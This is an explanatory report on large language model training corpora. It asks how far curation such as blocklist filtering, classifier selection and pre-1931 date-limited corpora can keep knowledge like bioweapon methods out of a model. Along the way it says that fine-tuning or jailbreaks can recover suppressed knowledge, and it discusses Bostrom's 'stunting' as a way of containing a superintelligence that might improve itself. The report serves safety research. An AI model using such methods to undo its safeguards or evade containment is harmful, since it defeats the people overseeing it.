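# Training corpora of large language models and how far curation can limit what a model knows

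## What does it mean to limit what a model knows?

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and predicts how it continues. Developers train it on a huge collection of text, the pretraining corpus, most of which comes from the web. Nearly all of the finished model's knowledge about the world comes from this corpus, so leaving text out is one way to keep knowledge from the model. Curation is any deliberate choice of what enters a corpus, whether people pick the documents or design rules and programs to do it. Developers curate mainly to make their models better, but some also do it to keep a model ignorant of particular things, such as laboratory methods that would help someone build a biological weapon. Whether they succeed depends partly on what counts as ignorance, because a model can fail one reasonable test of a piece of knowledge and pass another.

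### How a model learns from text

A model reads text as tokens, units that average about three quarters of an English word. During pretraining it receives a passage and, at each position, assigns a probability to every token that could come next. The training program compares these probabilities with the token that actually follows and computes a loss:

$$L(\theta) = -\sum_t \log p_\theta(x_t \mid x_1, \dots, x_{t-1})$$

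Here $x_t$ is the token at position $t$, and $\theta$ stands for the model's parameters, or weights, which are the adjustable numbers (usually billions of them) that determine its predictions. After each batch of text, the program shifts every weight slightly in the direction that would have reduced the loss.

When a model is trained on the sentence "The capital of Burkina Faso is Ouagadougou", raising the probability it gives the first token of the city's name from 1 to 50 per cent cuts its loss on that token from 4.6 to 0.7. Because training reduces the loss, the model's weights come to store the link between country and city, without anyone labelling the sentence as geography. Models learn grammar and spelling in the same way. *Reinforcement Mid-Training* (2025) attributes both a model's fluency and its broad knowledge of the world to pretraining.

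Most developers now train models in stages. Olmo 3, a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI, is a useful example because its developers published the training data for every stage. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes up to 5.9 trillion tokens of pretraining, then 100 billion tokens of mid-training, then another 50 or 100 billion to extend the length of text the models can handle. Mid-training, which some developers call annealing, uses a smaller and more specialised mix of data. Olmo 3's mix is rich in code, mathematics and question answering. *OctoThinker* (2025) traces the term "mid-training" to an OpenAI job description from mid-2024 and notes that it has no agreed definition. *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (2025) applies it to any phase between pretraining and post-training, typically with less data than pretraining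 and more than post-training.

Post-training shapes how the model answers. Developers give it example answers to imitate and pairs of better and worse answers to tell apart, and they reward it for correct answers. The imitation step is a form of fine-tuning, which is further training of an existing model on a smaller body of text. For the larger Olmo 3 model, post-training took about 9 of the 56 days between the start of training and the evaluation of the reasoning version.

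Researchers disagree about how much knowledge post-training adds. According to the superficial alignment hypothesis, a model acquires almost all its knowledge and abilities in pretraining, and post-training only teaches it which format to answer in. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues, 2026) tested this on mathematical reasoning, translation and instruction following by measuring how much extra information a model needs to perform well. Pretrained models could already reach strong scores, but they typically needed megabytes to gigabytes of added information. After post-training, they needed several orders of magnitude less to reach the same scores. This is consistent with post-training making existing knowledge easy to reach. Critics cited in the paper object that performance on many tasks keeps rising through a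 good deal of post-training, which would be odd if the model had already learned everything in pretraining.

Mid-training, which follows pretraining on web pages with more specialised text, makes it harder to limit what a model knows. *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (2025) reports controlled experiments in which mid-training followed by reinforcement learning beat reinforcement learning alone by 10.8 per cent on hard problems unlike those in training. The same experiments suggest that a model can carry its reasoning over to a rare kind of context only if pretraining included at least a little of that context. Anyone who wants to keep knowledge out therefore has to check the mid-training text as closely as the web pages, because a subject absent from the first five trillion tokens can still appear in the next hundred billion.

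### Facts, skills and propensities

A model learns several kinds of things from text, and some are more closely tied to particular documents than others. Facts are the easiest to locate. For example, WMDP, a public multiple-choice benchmark, uses harmless questions as a proxy for knowledge relevant to biological, chemical and cyber weapons. One of its biology questions is about which viral vectors transfer genes efficiently into both dividing and non-dividing cells. The answer is a few words long and appears almost only in virology papers and textbooks, so a developer could in principle find and remove those passages.

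Solving arithmetic word problems, such as how many fruits three apples and two oranges make, is a skill. Vergara-Browne and colleagues use it as an example of a task, which they define as a set of possible inputs with a probability for each, a set of possible outputs, and a function that scores how well an output matches an input. There are endlessly many such problems, so no list of facts covers the skill, and no single document teaches it. A model learns it from many kinds of text, including recipes, homework forums and invoices.

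A propensity is a tendency to behave in a certain way. For example, models tend to hallucinate, or produce fluent falsehoods, and a model may do so even when its weights hold the right answer. Under the safety chapter of the EU's code of practice for AI, providers must look for risk in a model's propensities as well as its capabilities, according to a summary by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University.

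The distinction matters for curation because a filter acts on documents. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025), a study of models trained on text without certain biology, speculates that filters work on knowledge because it is precise and comes from a small subset of documents, whereas a propensity such as toxicity needs no precise knowledge. Whether propensities respond to filtering remains an open question. Many abilities that worry people also combine knowledge with skill. Breaking into a computer takes facts about particular software and general programming skill, and most of that knowledge is dual-use, meaning that it has both legitimate and harmful uses.

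### Four tests of ignorance

Researchers can test whether a model lacks particular knowledge in several ways, which often give conflicting results. They can search the training corpus for text on the subject, question the model, ask the same questions with the relevant information in the prompt, or fine-tune the model and see how fast it learns.

A search of the corpus shows what the model had the chance to learn, which may differ from what it knows. *Natural Ungrokking* (2026) gives an example from a very small model of 11.5 million parameters. The model had learned a grammatical rule that a cue from a person's name overrides the pronoun that is more frequent overall. A change in the statistics of the surrounding text could make the model lose this rule even though every example of it stayed in the corpus. Nobody has shown that this happens in the same way in models a thousand times larger,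 but it is reason enough not to infer what a model knows from an inventory of its training text. A model may also know a fact that is absent from the corpus by inferring it from hints scattered over many documents, which researchers call out-of-context reasoning.

The closed-book test measures knowledge in the weights by checking whether the model can state a fact unaided. It is hard to run well because a model can score above chance on multiple-choice questions without knowing the subject. O'Brien and colleagues found that on the biology part of the WMDP benchmark, where blind guessing among four options yields 25 per cent, choosing the longest answer yields 46 per cent. They therefore dropped every question that three other models could answer from the options alone, which left 868. They also built a version in which the model never sees the options together, and compared the probability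 it gave each answer separately.

In the open-book test, the prompt supplies the information. O'Brien and colleagues took 1,000 abstracts of biology papers and had another model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, write a question on each one that a layperson would find hard without the abstract and trivial with it. Their filtered models scored close to chance when they had to rely on their weights, and far better when the prompt included the abstract, though still a little below a model with unfiltered training. Information in the prompt can therefore make up for most of what is missing from the weights, and a model with a search tool can find such information itself. A company that keeps its model on its own servers could benefit from this by training the model without some dual-use subject and connecting it to a database on that subject only for users it trusts.

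Fine-tuning gives the most demanding test, because it separates knowledge that is absent from knowledge that is merely hard to reach. Vergara-Browne and colleagues supply a definition that makes the idea exact. For a task $T$, a target score $\delta$ and a model with weights $\theta$, they define

$$C(T_\delta \mid \theta) = \min_P \{\mathrm{len}(P) : \mathrm{score}_T(P_\theta) \ge \delta\}$$

This is the length of the shortest program that reaches the target score when it can use the model, including any training examples in the program. The information that the model contains about the task is the length of the shortest program that reaches the same score without the model, minus this length. They applied the definition to ordinary models, but it also applies to models whose knowledge has been limited. A short program will restore knowledge that post-training has only suppressed, but the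 program must itself contain any needed knowledge that never entered the weights.

O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned their filtered models on 305 million tokens of the relevant biology papers, for about 10,000 steps, and the models still did worse than the unfiltered one. The training took only about 17 hours on two processors. The papers were harder to obtain, since making the WMDP datasets and questions had cost over $200,000. So whether a model "cannot learn it quickly" depends as much on the attacker's budget as on the model. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, instead measure the computation needed, and report that their filter slowed their largest models' learning of medicine by a factor of 7,000.

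No experiment of this kind can prove that a model doesn't know something. The shortest program in the definition is uncomputable, so researchers know only the length of the shortest one they have found. A successful attack shows that the knowledge was within reach, but when an attack fails, a different method might still extract more, as O'Brien and colleagues concede about their own models.

### Why a refusal is not ignorance

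A commercial chatbot will refuse to give the recipe for a nerve agent. That refusal is a propensity instilled by post-training, and it passes none of the four tests. The text may well have been in the corpus, the weights may hold the answer, and a cleverly worded prompt, or jailbreak, may draw it out. Refusal also does not stop the model from understanding a document it is given or from learning more through fine-tuning. EleutherAI, the non-profit laboratory that led the filtering study *Deep Ignorance*, writes in a blog post about the work that a model that does not know how to make a bomb is of little help to a bomber even if it never refuses.

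A model that lacks knowledge of a subject won't necessarily refuse questions about it, and may instead answer them incorrectly. Developers who want a model to lack the knowledge and also refuse the questions have to train for both. This seems feasible, since Rathi and Radford found that they could still align their models on medicine after filtering it out of the training data.

Some post-training methods, such as circuit breaking, do more than train a model to refuse. Circuit breaking disrupts the model's internal processing when a forbidden subject comes up. In experiments by O'Brien and colleagues, it worked well on closed-book questions and also kept the model from answering open-book questions, which filtering could not do. But when they fine-tuned the model on ordinary encyclopaedia articles with no weapons-related biology in them, the knowledge soon returned. Anyone who had tested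 the model only by asking it questions would have judged it safely ignorant.

### Choosing text in and filtering text out

Developers can restrict a corpus by starting from nothing and choosing texts to include, or by starting from everything and filtering texts out. Ettinger and colleagues made considerable use of the first approach for Olmo 3, composing a mix of about 6 trillion tokens from a pool of 9 trillion tokens of cleaned text and repeating the better documents to give them extra weight. O'Brien and colleagues took the second approach, using a blocklist, a list of words whose presence flags a document. Their strictest version removed the 8.42 per cent of pretraining documents that contained at least two blocklisted terms and kept the rest.

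If developers select which texts to include, overlooking a document loses a little useful knowledge, but if they filter texts out, overlooking one leaves unwanted text in the corpus. A filter's performance is measured by recall, the share of the target text that it catches, and precision, the share of the text it removes that really was target text. Low recall leaves the model with some of the target domain, the knowledge it should lack, while low precision damages the retained domain, the knowledge it should keep.

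People can apply either approach by reading, but only to a small body of text. For a larger one, they label a sample of documents, train a small model called a classifier on the labels, and use it to score the rest. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) points out that the labelling still takes a great deal of human work. A language model can do some of the labelling, however. O'Brien and colleagues trained their classifier on 198,184 documents, of which experts had labelled the biology papers and a language model had labelled the general text.

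### Reasons for restricting what a model knows

Concern about misuse drives most of the current research. It is greatest for open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, run and train further. The developer cannot recall the copies or monitor their use, and O'Brien and colleagues report that a few hundred steps of fine-tuning, or fewer, reliably undo earlier safeguards. Removing a model's refusals is easier than teaching it knowledge it lacks.

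Another reason to curate training data is legal. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists fewer copyright and privacy violations among the benefits of curation. The relevant test here is usually searching the corpus, because a rights holder may object to the copying of a novel whether or not the model can recite it.

Researchers also withhold text so that they can interpret experimental results correctly. If test questions leak into the training data, a high score is not evidence of ability. Ettinger and colleagues cite reinforcement-learning studies in which rewards unrelated to the right answer worked as well as real ones. Such leaks can produce this result, so the team removed overlapping material from its own reinforcement-learning data. EleutherAI trained its models identically except for the filtered documents, so that it could attribute any difference between them to the missing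 text.

The oldest of these motives in the theoretical literature is containment. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom considered how people might control a machine far more intelligent than themselves. One method he examined was "stunting", which means limiting the system's intellectual faculties or its access to information. Builders might run it on slow hardware, or give it only facts about petroleum engineering or peptide chemistry. Bostrom saw a dilemma, because a system stunted too little may find a way to make itself more intelligent, but one stunted too much is just another unintelligent program.

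Bostrom also doubted that withholding information would work on a superintelligence. He argued that no fact is inherently "about" one topic, because what it bears on depends on what else the reasoner knows. A database of peptide chemistry, for example, contains clues about the instruments chemists use, the industry that built them, and the brains and societies that thought the research worth doing. A superintelligence might learn still more by examining its own design, or deduce likely laws of physics from first principles. Bostrom concluded that it would be imprudent to make information deprivation the main check on such a system, though it might help during development, for instance by letting builders test the system at reduced levels of ability. *Superintelligence 13*, a reading-group post on the chapter, is more skeptical of the whole family of methods and suggests that they merely stall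 a superintelligence.

Bostrom's argument is about a hypothetical machine, and today's language models fall well short of deducing physics from nothing. His point about topics still applies to them, because every filter has to separate material about the target domain from everything else. He treated faculties and information as separate things to limit, and imagined a system that could reason superbly while knowing only petroleum engineering. A language model, however, learns to reason largely from the same text that gives it its facts. This makes his dilemma worse, because a corpus narrow enough to guarantee ignorance would also produce a model that can do very little.

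## How large are training corpora, and how much of them can people check?

The largest training corpora have grown about a hundredfold in a few years. Models trained on the Pile, an English-language collection from 2020, learned from about 300 billion tokens. Meta used 1.8 trillion for Llama 2 and 15.6 trillion for Llama 3, according to figures collected in *Language Models Represent and Transform Concepts with Shared Geometry* (2026). The Chinese company Moonshot AI reports 15.5 trillion in *Kimi K2* (2025). DeepSeek trained the larger of its two V4 models on 33 trillion (*DeepSeek-V4*, 2026). Alibaba trained its Qwen3 models on about 36 trillion, in 119 languages and dialects (*Qwen3 Technical Report*, 2025).

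These counts are only a rough measure of how much text a model was trained on, because developers cut text into tokens differently. *Motif 3* (2026) reports 12.5 trillion tokens using its developers' own method, and estimates that the same text would come to more than 15 trillion with any of the other methods compared. Token counts also include repeated text. The largest OLMo 2 model, a predecessor of Olmo 3, trained on 6 trillion tokens by going through its corpus one and a half times, according to *OLMo-Detect* (2026).

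### What the corpora contain

Among recent developers, the Olmo 3 team gives an unusually full breakdown. Ettinger and colleagues list the tokens from each source in their cleaned pool and in the mix they used for pretraining:

| Source | Tokens in pool | Tokens in mix | Share of mix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web pages from Common Crawl | 8.14 trillion | 4.51 trillion | 76.1% |
| Academic PDFs | 972 billion | 805 billion | 13.6% |
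| Code from GitHub | 137 billion | 409 billion | 6.9% |
| Mathematical web pages | 34.1 billion | 152 billion | 2.6% |
| Scientific preprints in LaTeX | 21.4 billion | 50.8 billion | 0.9% |
| Wikipedia and Wikibooks | 3.69 billion | 2.51 billion | 0.04% |
| Total | 9.31 trillion | 5.93 trillion | 100% |

The team repeated the code and mathematics data, the mathematics more than four times on average, so both make up a larger share of the mix than of the pool. Wikipedia supplies about one token in 2,400. People therefore know only a tiny part of the corpus well, and most of what the model learns about any subject probably comes from web pages that nobody on the team has seen.

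Language models generate a growing share of the text. DatologyAI, which prepared the data for Arcee's Trinity Large, generated over 8 trillion tokens this way, mostly by rephrasing web pages. *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026) says that the full mix had 20 trillion tokens and that the model was trained on 17 trillion of them. The Korean company Upstage generated 4.5 trillion of the 19.7 trillion tokens it prepared for its Solar Open model, and synthetic text makes up as much as 64 per cent of the later phases of training, according to *Solar Open Technical Report* (2026).

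Rephrasing training text helps models absorb facts. The Kimi team trained an early version of its model on encyclopaedia text and then tested it on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. The model answered 23.8 per cent correctly when the original text was repeated ten times, and 28.9 per cent when it saw ten different rewordings once each. Rewording complicates efforts to keep a subject out of a corpus, because it conveys the same facts in words that a search for the original would miss. A textbook written by a model may also contain facts from that model's own training. Developers disagree about how much synthetic text they want. For example, *GLM-5* (2026) describes filters that keep it out of the mathematics and science data.

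### Shared sources and undisclosed ones

Much of this text comes from Common Crawl, a non-profit organisation that crawls the web and publishes the pages for anyone to download. Other groups clean its archive and publish the results. DCLM-Baseline, for example, is the top tenth of a deduplicated web collection, as ranked by a quality classifier. Hugging Face publishes FineWeb and its multilingual successor, FineWeb2, and NVIDIA publishes a family of corpora called Nemotron.

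Many developers build on these collections. About 70 per cent of Motif 3's corpus comes from Nemotron. SK Telecom trained A.X K2 on 8.2 trillion tokens, drawing on Nemotron for English and FineWeb2 for other languages, according to *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026). *KORMo* (2025) describes a smaller Korean model whose developers took English text from DCLM, Nemotron and a filtered descendant of FineWeb.

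So an oversight by one of these groups affects many models, and carefully removing a dangerous subject from a public corpus could benefit just as many. The removal would help less if developers combined several collections, as the KORMo team did, because a page removed from one may remain in another.

The companies behind the best-known closed models publish far less. OpenAI's 2023 technical report on GPT-4 gave no details of how the company built its dataset. Since then, system cards from OpenAI and Anthropic have typically named broad kinds of sources, such as public web pages and licensed data, without giving amounts.

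Developers who publish a model's weights can still withhold its training data. DeepSeek names the categories in its corpus, including mathematics, code, web pages and long documents, but not how much of the corpus each makes up. Ettinger and colleagues complain that leading open research on reinforcement learning starts from open-weight models whose developers have disclosed neither the pretraining nor the mid-training data. For most models, outsiders cannot search the corpus and have to question the model or fine-tune it instead.

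### From crawl to corpus

The Olmo 3 team published document counts for most steps of its pipeline, so readers can see where people make decisions. People make decisions at nearly every step, but these are almost always about rules rather than individual documents.

**Crawling.** The team started with 104 Common Crawl snapshots, which held 252.6 billion documents. For academic papers, it ran its own crawler from academic sites and paper repositories and collected 238 million PDFs without bypassing paywalls. Where a crawler starts and what it may access already limit what a model can know. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) checked how many of the useful factual pages among the top five search results were in its own corpus. The final selection included 35 per cent of them, filters had discarded another 24 per cent, and 41 per cent had never been in the raw corpus.

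**Extracting text.** A saved web page contains menus, scripts and footers as well as an article, so a program has to pick out the main text. Common Crawl offers ready-made text files, but the developers of a Turkish model avoided them because they still contained menus (*MoganBert-TR*, 2026). Text is harder to extract from PDFs. The Olmo team transcribed them with a language model and dropped any document in which transcription failed on more than one page in 250.

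**Applying simple rules.** Next, the team blocked web addresses associated with spam and adult content. It dropped documents that were too short, too long, too repetitive or too full of symbols, and used a small classifier to keep only those in English. These rules removed 84.6 per cent of the documents and left 38.8 billion. People set the thresholds, often using a proxy for quality. OLMo 2's code, for instance, came only from GitHub projects that at least two users had starred. A careless rule can remove most of a subject. C4, an early web corpus, lost most of its code because its builders discarded every page with a curly bracket.

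**Removing duplicates.** Two thirds of the remaining documents were exact copies of others. Removing them left 12.8 billion. To find near-copies, such as one press release on many sites, developers commonly use a method called MinHash. A program cuts each document into short overlapping sequences of words, turns every sequence into a number with a scrambling function, and keeps the smallest number. If $A$ and $B$ are the sets of sequences in two documents, the probability that their smallest numbers match is the overlap between the sets:

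$$J = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}$$

The program repeats this with many scrambling functions. The MoganBert-TR team used 14 groups of 8 functions. If two documents count as likely copies when all 8 numbers match in at least one group, the probability of catching them is

$$1 - (1 - J^8)^{14}$$

This is about 5 per cent for documents that share half their sequences, 77 per cent for those that share three quarters, and over 99.9 per cent for those that share nine tenths. The Olmo team used its own version of the method, kept the most recent document from each cluster, and then cut repeated passages from the remaining documents. That left 9.7 billion web documents.

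Deduplication does little to limit what a model knows. It leaves at least one copy of everything in the corpus, and it generally keeps both of two articles that explain the same laboratory method in different words, because their text hardly overlaps.

The Olmo team sorted the web pages into 24 topics and, within each topic, into 20 levels of quality. The quality scores came from a classifier trained on examples of good and bad text. The good examples were answers from a Reddit forum where people explain things simply, along with instructions and conversations written for or with chatbots. The bad examples were a sample of ordinary web pages. The team's choice of examples therefore defined quality, for billions of pages, as resemblance to a helpful explanation.

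Quality filters may also favour knowledge that someone else wants to remove. For example, the GLM-5 team trained a second classifier on Wikipedia entries and labels from a language model to find pages that contain rare facts but would otherwise score poorly.

**Mixing.** Finally, developers decide how much of each source to use. The Olmo team trained many tiny models of 30 million parameters, each on a different mix, and used their test scores to fit a formula that predicts scores from the proportions. The team then chose the mix with the best predicted average, subject to limits on repetition, and allowed the best web pages to appear up to seven times. The resulting mix contained far more science, technology and software than the web does. People influence the mix by choosing the tests. The team got different mixes when it favoured tests of coding, mathematics or question answering, so a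 developer who wants a model that programs well will add programming text without deciding anything about particular documents.

The team came closest to judging documents directly when it filtered the PDFs for personal information. Human annotators identified which kinds of document are meant for the public. For example, a conference paper may name its authors and their employers, but a bank statement with the same details does not belong in a corpus. Language models then applied these distinctions to the whole collection. One checked the first page of each PDF, and a smaller one checked the first 5,000 characters. This removed 4.9 per cent of the PDFs, but it could have missed private details in an appendix.

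### How long would it take to read everything?

Take a corpus of 15 trillion tokens, slightly smaller than Kimi K2's. At three quarters of a word per token, it contains about 11 trillion words. Someone who reads 250 words a minute for 2,000 hours a year would need

$$\frac{15 \times 10^{12} \times 0.75}{250 \times 60 \times 2{,}000} \approx 375{,}000 \text{ years}$$

A thousand full-time readers would still need 375 years. The cost is also prohibitive. Reading Olmo 3's 5.93 trillion tokens would take almost 300 million hours and cost about $6 billion at $20 an hour. Ettinger and colleagues estimate that the computing to train the larger model cost $2.75 million, so checking the text by hand would cost roughly 2,000 times as much as training on it.

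These figures overstate the work somewhat, since nobody needs to read duplicates and a glance is enough to reject many pages. But even at ten seconds per document, checking a pool of 10 billion documents would take almost 14,000 person-years. Developers who describe a large dataset as hand-picked therefore can't have read all of it. Upstage reports that it "manually" curated 0.4 trillion tokens of financial, legal and medical text. Reading that much would take 10,000 person-years, so people presumably chose the sources and used software to select the documents.

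A hundred people could read about 4 billion tokens in a year. That is less than 0.03 per cent of the 15 trillion, but slightly more than all the Wikipedia and Wikibooks text in Olmo 3's pool. People could check a corpus of that size line by line, though it would be over a thousand times smaller than the corpora used to train current models.

### What a sample can show

Reading a random sample is the obvious alternative, and it works well for problems that are common. If 1 per cent of documents are garbled, a sample of 10,000 will contain about a hundred of them. It works much less well for showing that something is absent. If a share $p$ of the documents contains the target text, the probability of finding none in a sample of $n$ is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this to 5 per cent gives the largest share that a clean sample leaves plausible at 95 per cent confidence:

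$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

For 10,000 documents, this is about 0.03 per cent. A corpus of 10 billion documents, close to the size of Olmo 3's pool, could therefore still include up to 3 million documents about the forbidden subject.

To tighten the bound to 1,000 such documents, readers would need to check a sample of 30 million and find none. The average document in Olmo 3's pool has about 930 tokens, so this would take around 700 person-years. The calculation assumes that readers recognise the target text whenever they see it. If they miss half of it, as someone without training in virology might, the bound doubles.

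Developers can find more target text per hour by reading where they expect it, for instance among virology papers or pages that a classifier has flagged. But a clean result then applies only to the pages they searched, so they still need to sample the remaining pages at random.

### What audits have found

The best-known hand audit is by Julia Kreutzer and colleagues, who in 2022 had volunteers read samples from multilingual web corpora. Some of the collections for less widely used languages contained no usable text, and others had the wrong language label. Even people who barely knew the language could easily spot many of these faults.

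More recent manual checks tend to be small. *SomaliWeb v1* (2026) documents a corpus of Somali web pages. A native speaker checked 20 random documents from it and found all of them well formed. By the formula above, up to 14 per cent of the corpus could still be faulty. The developers promise a fuller audit.

Reading a few pages can still be useful when a fault affects an entire source. *Agaram 2.5B* (2026) describes a Tamil model whose developers read samples of their data and found that one collection had placeholders in place of numbers and English words. They removed the whole collection. Reading samples is less reliable for finding a few hundred dangerous documents, which may make up only a small part of any source.

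People can also search corpora that are too large to read. In "What's In My Big Data?", Yanai Elazar and colleagues built tools for counting and searching across several large corpora, and found many duplicates, personal details, toxic passages and benchmark questions. A later tool, infini-gram, finds exact phrases using a sorted index of every position in a corpus. Each comparison halves the part of the index left to search, so about 41 comparisons can locate a phrase among 2.6 trillion tokens. *Who Put the I in AI?* (2026) reports phrase counts from a corpus of that size and another of 383 billion tokens.

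The same work shows how literal such searches are. The counts had to cover upper and lower case separately, as well as straight and curly apostrophes, and they miss any passage that expresses the same idea in other words. A search can establish that a known phrase is present, but showing that a subject is absent would require thinking of every way of writing about it. The counts for OLMo 2 are also approximate, because the larger corpus was only a stand-in for the mix that model learned from.

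Automatic labelling comes closer to covering a whole corpus. Alibaba's team labelled over 30 trillion tokens of Qwen3's data by educational value, field, domain and safety. The AliceAI team found that scoring its whole corpus with the larger of its two classifiers would have taken more than 200,000 GPU-hours. At the $2 an hour that Ettinger and colleagues assume, that would cost about $400,000, a tiny fraction of what human readers would cost. But the labels also need checking, and people can check only a sample of them.

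## What does a model learn from a corpus of chosen texts?

The strictest way to curate a corpus is to start from nothing and admit only texts that meet a chosen standard, such as having appeared before a certain year, using only simple words or carrying an open licence. People can apply such a standard to whole collections without reading them. But the resulting corpora are much smaller than the web, and the models trained on them are weaker. The models may also learn things the standard was meant to exclude, because some texts are admitted by mistake and because developers often use other models to write or select part of the training data.

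### A model trained on text from before 1931

When a corpus stops at a certain date, it is easier to work out what a model trained on it shouldn't know, since nobody writing in 1925 could have explained how to program a computer. In *Introducing talkie*, Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) describe training a 13-billion-parameter model, the largest of its kind they know of, on 260 billion tokens of English from before 1931, including books, newspapers, scientific journals, patents and case law. The corpus is about one-sixtieth the size of Kimi K2's. They chose the end of 1930 as the cutoff because older works are out of copyright in the United States, and kept mainly to English because checking the data takes deep familiarity with the documents.

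To measure how the date limit affected talkie, its developers trained a second model with the same architecture and the same amount of computation on FineWeb, a cleaned collection of modern web pages. On average, talkie did worse than the second model on standard tests, though the two were similar on basic language understanding and numeracy. Leaving out the questions that would have been anachronistic in 1930 roughly halved the gap.

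Some of the remaining gap probably comes from transcription errors and differences in subject matter rather than from dates. Every text in talkie's corpus came from paper, so a program had to transcribe it, and such programs make many mistakes with old print. In controlled experiments, Levine and colleagues found that models trained on conventional machine transcriptions reached only 30 per cent of the performance of models trained on human transcriptions of the same texts with the same amount of computation. Simple clean-up rules raised this to 70 per cent. The developers also warn, in the README of the project's code repository, talkie-lm, that the two corpora differ in subject matter.

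Training on old-fashioned prose also makes modern tests harder for a model. Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026), in *A Language Model from 1913*, took questions from HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most sensible continuation of an everyday scene, and had a modern model rewrite them in the style of around 1800. Their own model, TypewriterLM, rose from 36.2 to 40.0 per cent, while Qwen3-4B, a modern model, fell from 66.2 to 54.0. talkie's score barely changed. A comparison with a web-trained twin therefore measures how much learning from a particular body of old text lowers a model's score, which is not the same as how much ignorance of everything after 1930 lowers it.

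To test that ignorance, Levine and colleagues measured how much later events surprised the model. They took nearly 5,000 short descriptions of historical events from a *New York Times* feature and computed, for each one,

$$\text{surprise} = \frac{-\log_2 p_\theta(\text{description})}{\text{length in bytes}}$$

Here $p_\theta$ is the probability that the model assigns to the whole description, and a byte is roughly one letter. Average surprise rose for events after 1930, especially those of the 1950s and 1960s, and then levelled off. This rise probably reflects missing knowledge rather than later events being harder to describe predictably, because when Luo and colleagues ran a similar test on a modern Llama model, average surprise stayed roughly flat across the centuries.

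According to The Decoder's *Here is what an LLM that knows nothing after 1930 thinks*, talkie's answers described 2026 as a world of steamships and iron railroads, and called a second world war unlikely because "the madness of 1914-1918 has passed away." In *Introducing talkie*, Willison (2026) asked the model to draw a pelican riding a bicycle in SVG, a computer graphics format. The reply stated that someone had generated such an SVG in 1860, and gave no sign that the question was about something absent from the model's training texts.

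### Learning Python without having seen a computer

Talkie's corpus predates digital computers, so it can be used to test whether a model can learn programming from a few examples. Levine and colleagues gave pairs of old-text and web-trained models some Python functions in the prompt, followed by problems from HumanEval, a standard programming test. They counted a problem as solved if at least one of 100 attempts was correct. This is lenient, since a model with a 1 per cent chance of solving a given problem on each attempt would pass 63 per cent of the time. The old-text models still did far worse than the web-trained ones, though they improved slowly with scale.

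All their correct solutions were one-line programs or small changes to an example. In the most interesting one, the prompt included a function that encodes a message by shifting every letter five places along the alphabet, and talkie wrote the decoder by changing a plus sign to a minus. The developers take this as a sign that it understands inverse functions. Changing one character is weak evidence for that, although talkie did have to choose the right one.

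Fine-tuning closed much more of the gap. In *talkie-1930-coder*, posted on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, ricdomolm reports training talkie on 100,000 records of software agents at work and then testing it on 446 real programming problems. Over five runs, it solved an average of 20 problems, or 4.48 per cent, with individual runs ranging from 16 to 23. The web-trained twin, after the same fine-tuning, solved 5.75 per cent, only about six problems more. So pretraining without any code seems to have put talkie at little disadvantage after this much fine-tuning. But both models solved so few problems that the test could easily have missed a real difference in ability.

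### How later knowledge gets in

A corpus limited by date can still contain later text, because a library may record the wrong year or an old book may come with a modern introduction or footnotes. Levine and colleagues built a classifier to detect sequences of words that didn't fit the period and used it to filter their corpus, but some later text remained. An earlier version of talkie with 7 billion parameters had clearly learned about Franklin Roosevelt's presidency and New Deal laws. The larger version has also learned some details of the Second World War, the United Nations and the division of Germany.

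Better transcription could make the problem worse. Levine and colleagues found that transcription programs based on language models make fewer mistakes but sometimes insert modern facts that are not on the page. The team is developing its own transcription system for historical documents.

Luo and colleagues found a subtler fault while building TypewriterLM, a 7.24-billion-parameter model trained on 54 billion tokens of text dated 1700 to 1913. Almost 98 per cent of this text came from Harvard Library's digitised books. They removed ownership stamps, catalogue numbers, web addresses and other modern additions. But the catalogue date for a journal or other series can be the year the series began, so any later volume of a series founded before 1913 could pass the filter. The developers traced two of the model's answers, about the founding of Czecho-Slovakia in 1918 and the US Civil Rights Act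 of 1964, to volumes misdated in this way.

Post-training can also introduce modern influence, because there were no example chatbot conversations in 1930. Levine and colleagues first made question-and-answer pairs from etiquette manuals, cookbooks, encyclopaedias and similar books. They then had Claude Sonnet 4.6 judge talkie's answers, trained talkie towards the ones it preferred, and finished with synthetic conversations between talkie and Claude Opus 4.6. The judge's average rating for following instructions rose from 2.0 to 3.4 out of 5. The developers concede that this training inevitably makes talkie's behaviour anachronistic, and report that the smaller version was "speaking in listicles" afterwards. Willison, who has long been interested in models trained only on licensed or out-of-copyright text, thinks talkie's base model qualifies but its chat version does not.

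Luo and colleagues were stricter, accepting an example answer only if every word in it appeared in the historical passage behind it or on a short list of function words such as "the" and "thou". Claude Opus wrote the questions for the first 1,000 answers, and people checked the questions for knowledge from after the period. Luo and colleagues then fine-tuned their own model to write questions for a much larger set. One version of the resulting chatbot, TypewriterLM, won 46.5 per cent of comparisons with GPT-1900, whose developer used answers written freely by modern models. TypewriterLM has more than twice as many parameters as GPT-1900, so the strictness may have reduced its ability somewhat.

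### How developers test for leaks

Average surprise shows broad ignorance, but a few leaked facts would hardly change it. So Luo and colleagues also asked models about 1,744 events from Wikipedia's timelines, and had a modern model judge whether each answer contained correct information beyond that in the question. The table shows these results for the chat versions of five date-limited models, along with the base models' scores on HellaSwag and on ARC-Easy, a school science test. Guessing would score about 25 per cent on either test.

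| Model | Period of texts | Parameters | ARC-Easy | HellaSwag | Events known, before cutoff | Events known, after cutoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TimeCapsuleLLM | 1800–1875 | 1.2 billion | 30.3% | 25.9% | 0.5% | 0.0% |
| Mr. Chatterbox | 1837–1899 | 0.34 billion | 33.9% | 28.2% | 1.2% | 0.1% |
| GPT-1900 | to 1900 | 3.3 billion | 36.7% | 32.3% | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| TypewriterLM | 1700–1913 | 7.2 billion | 43.3% | 36.1% | 20.3% | 0.6% |
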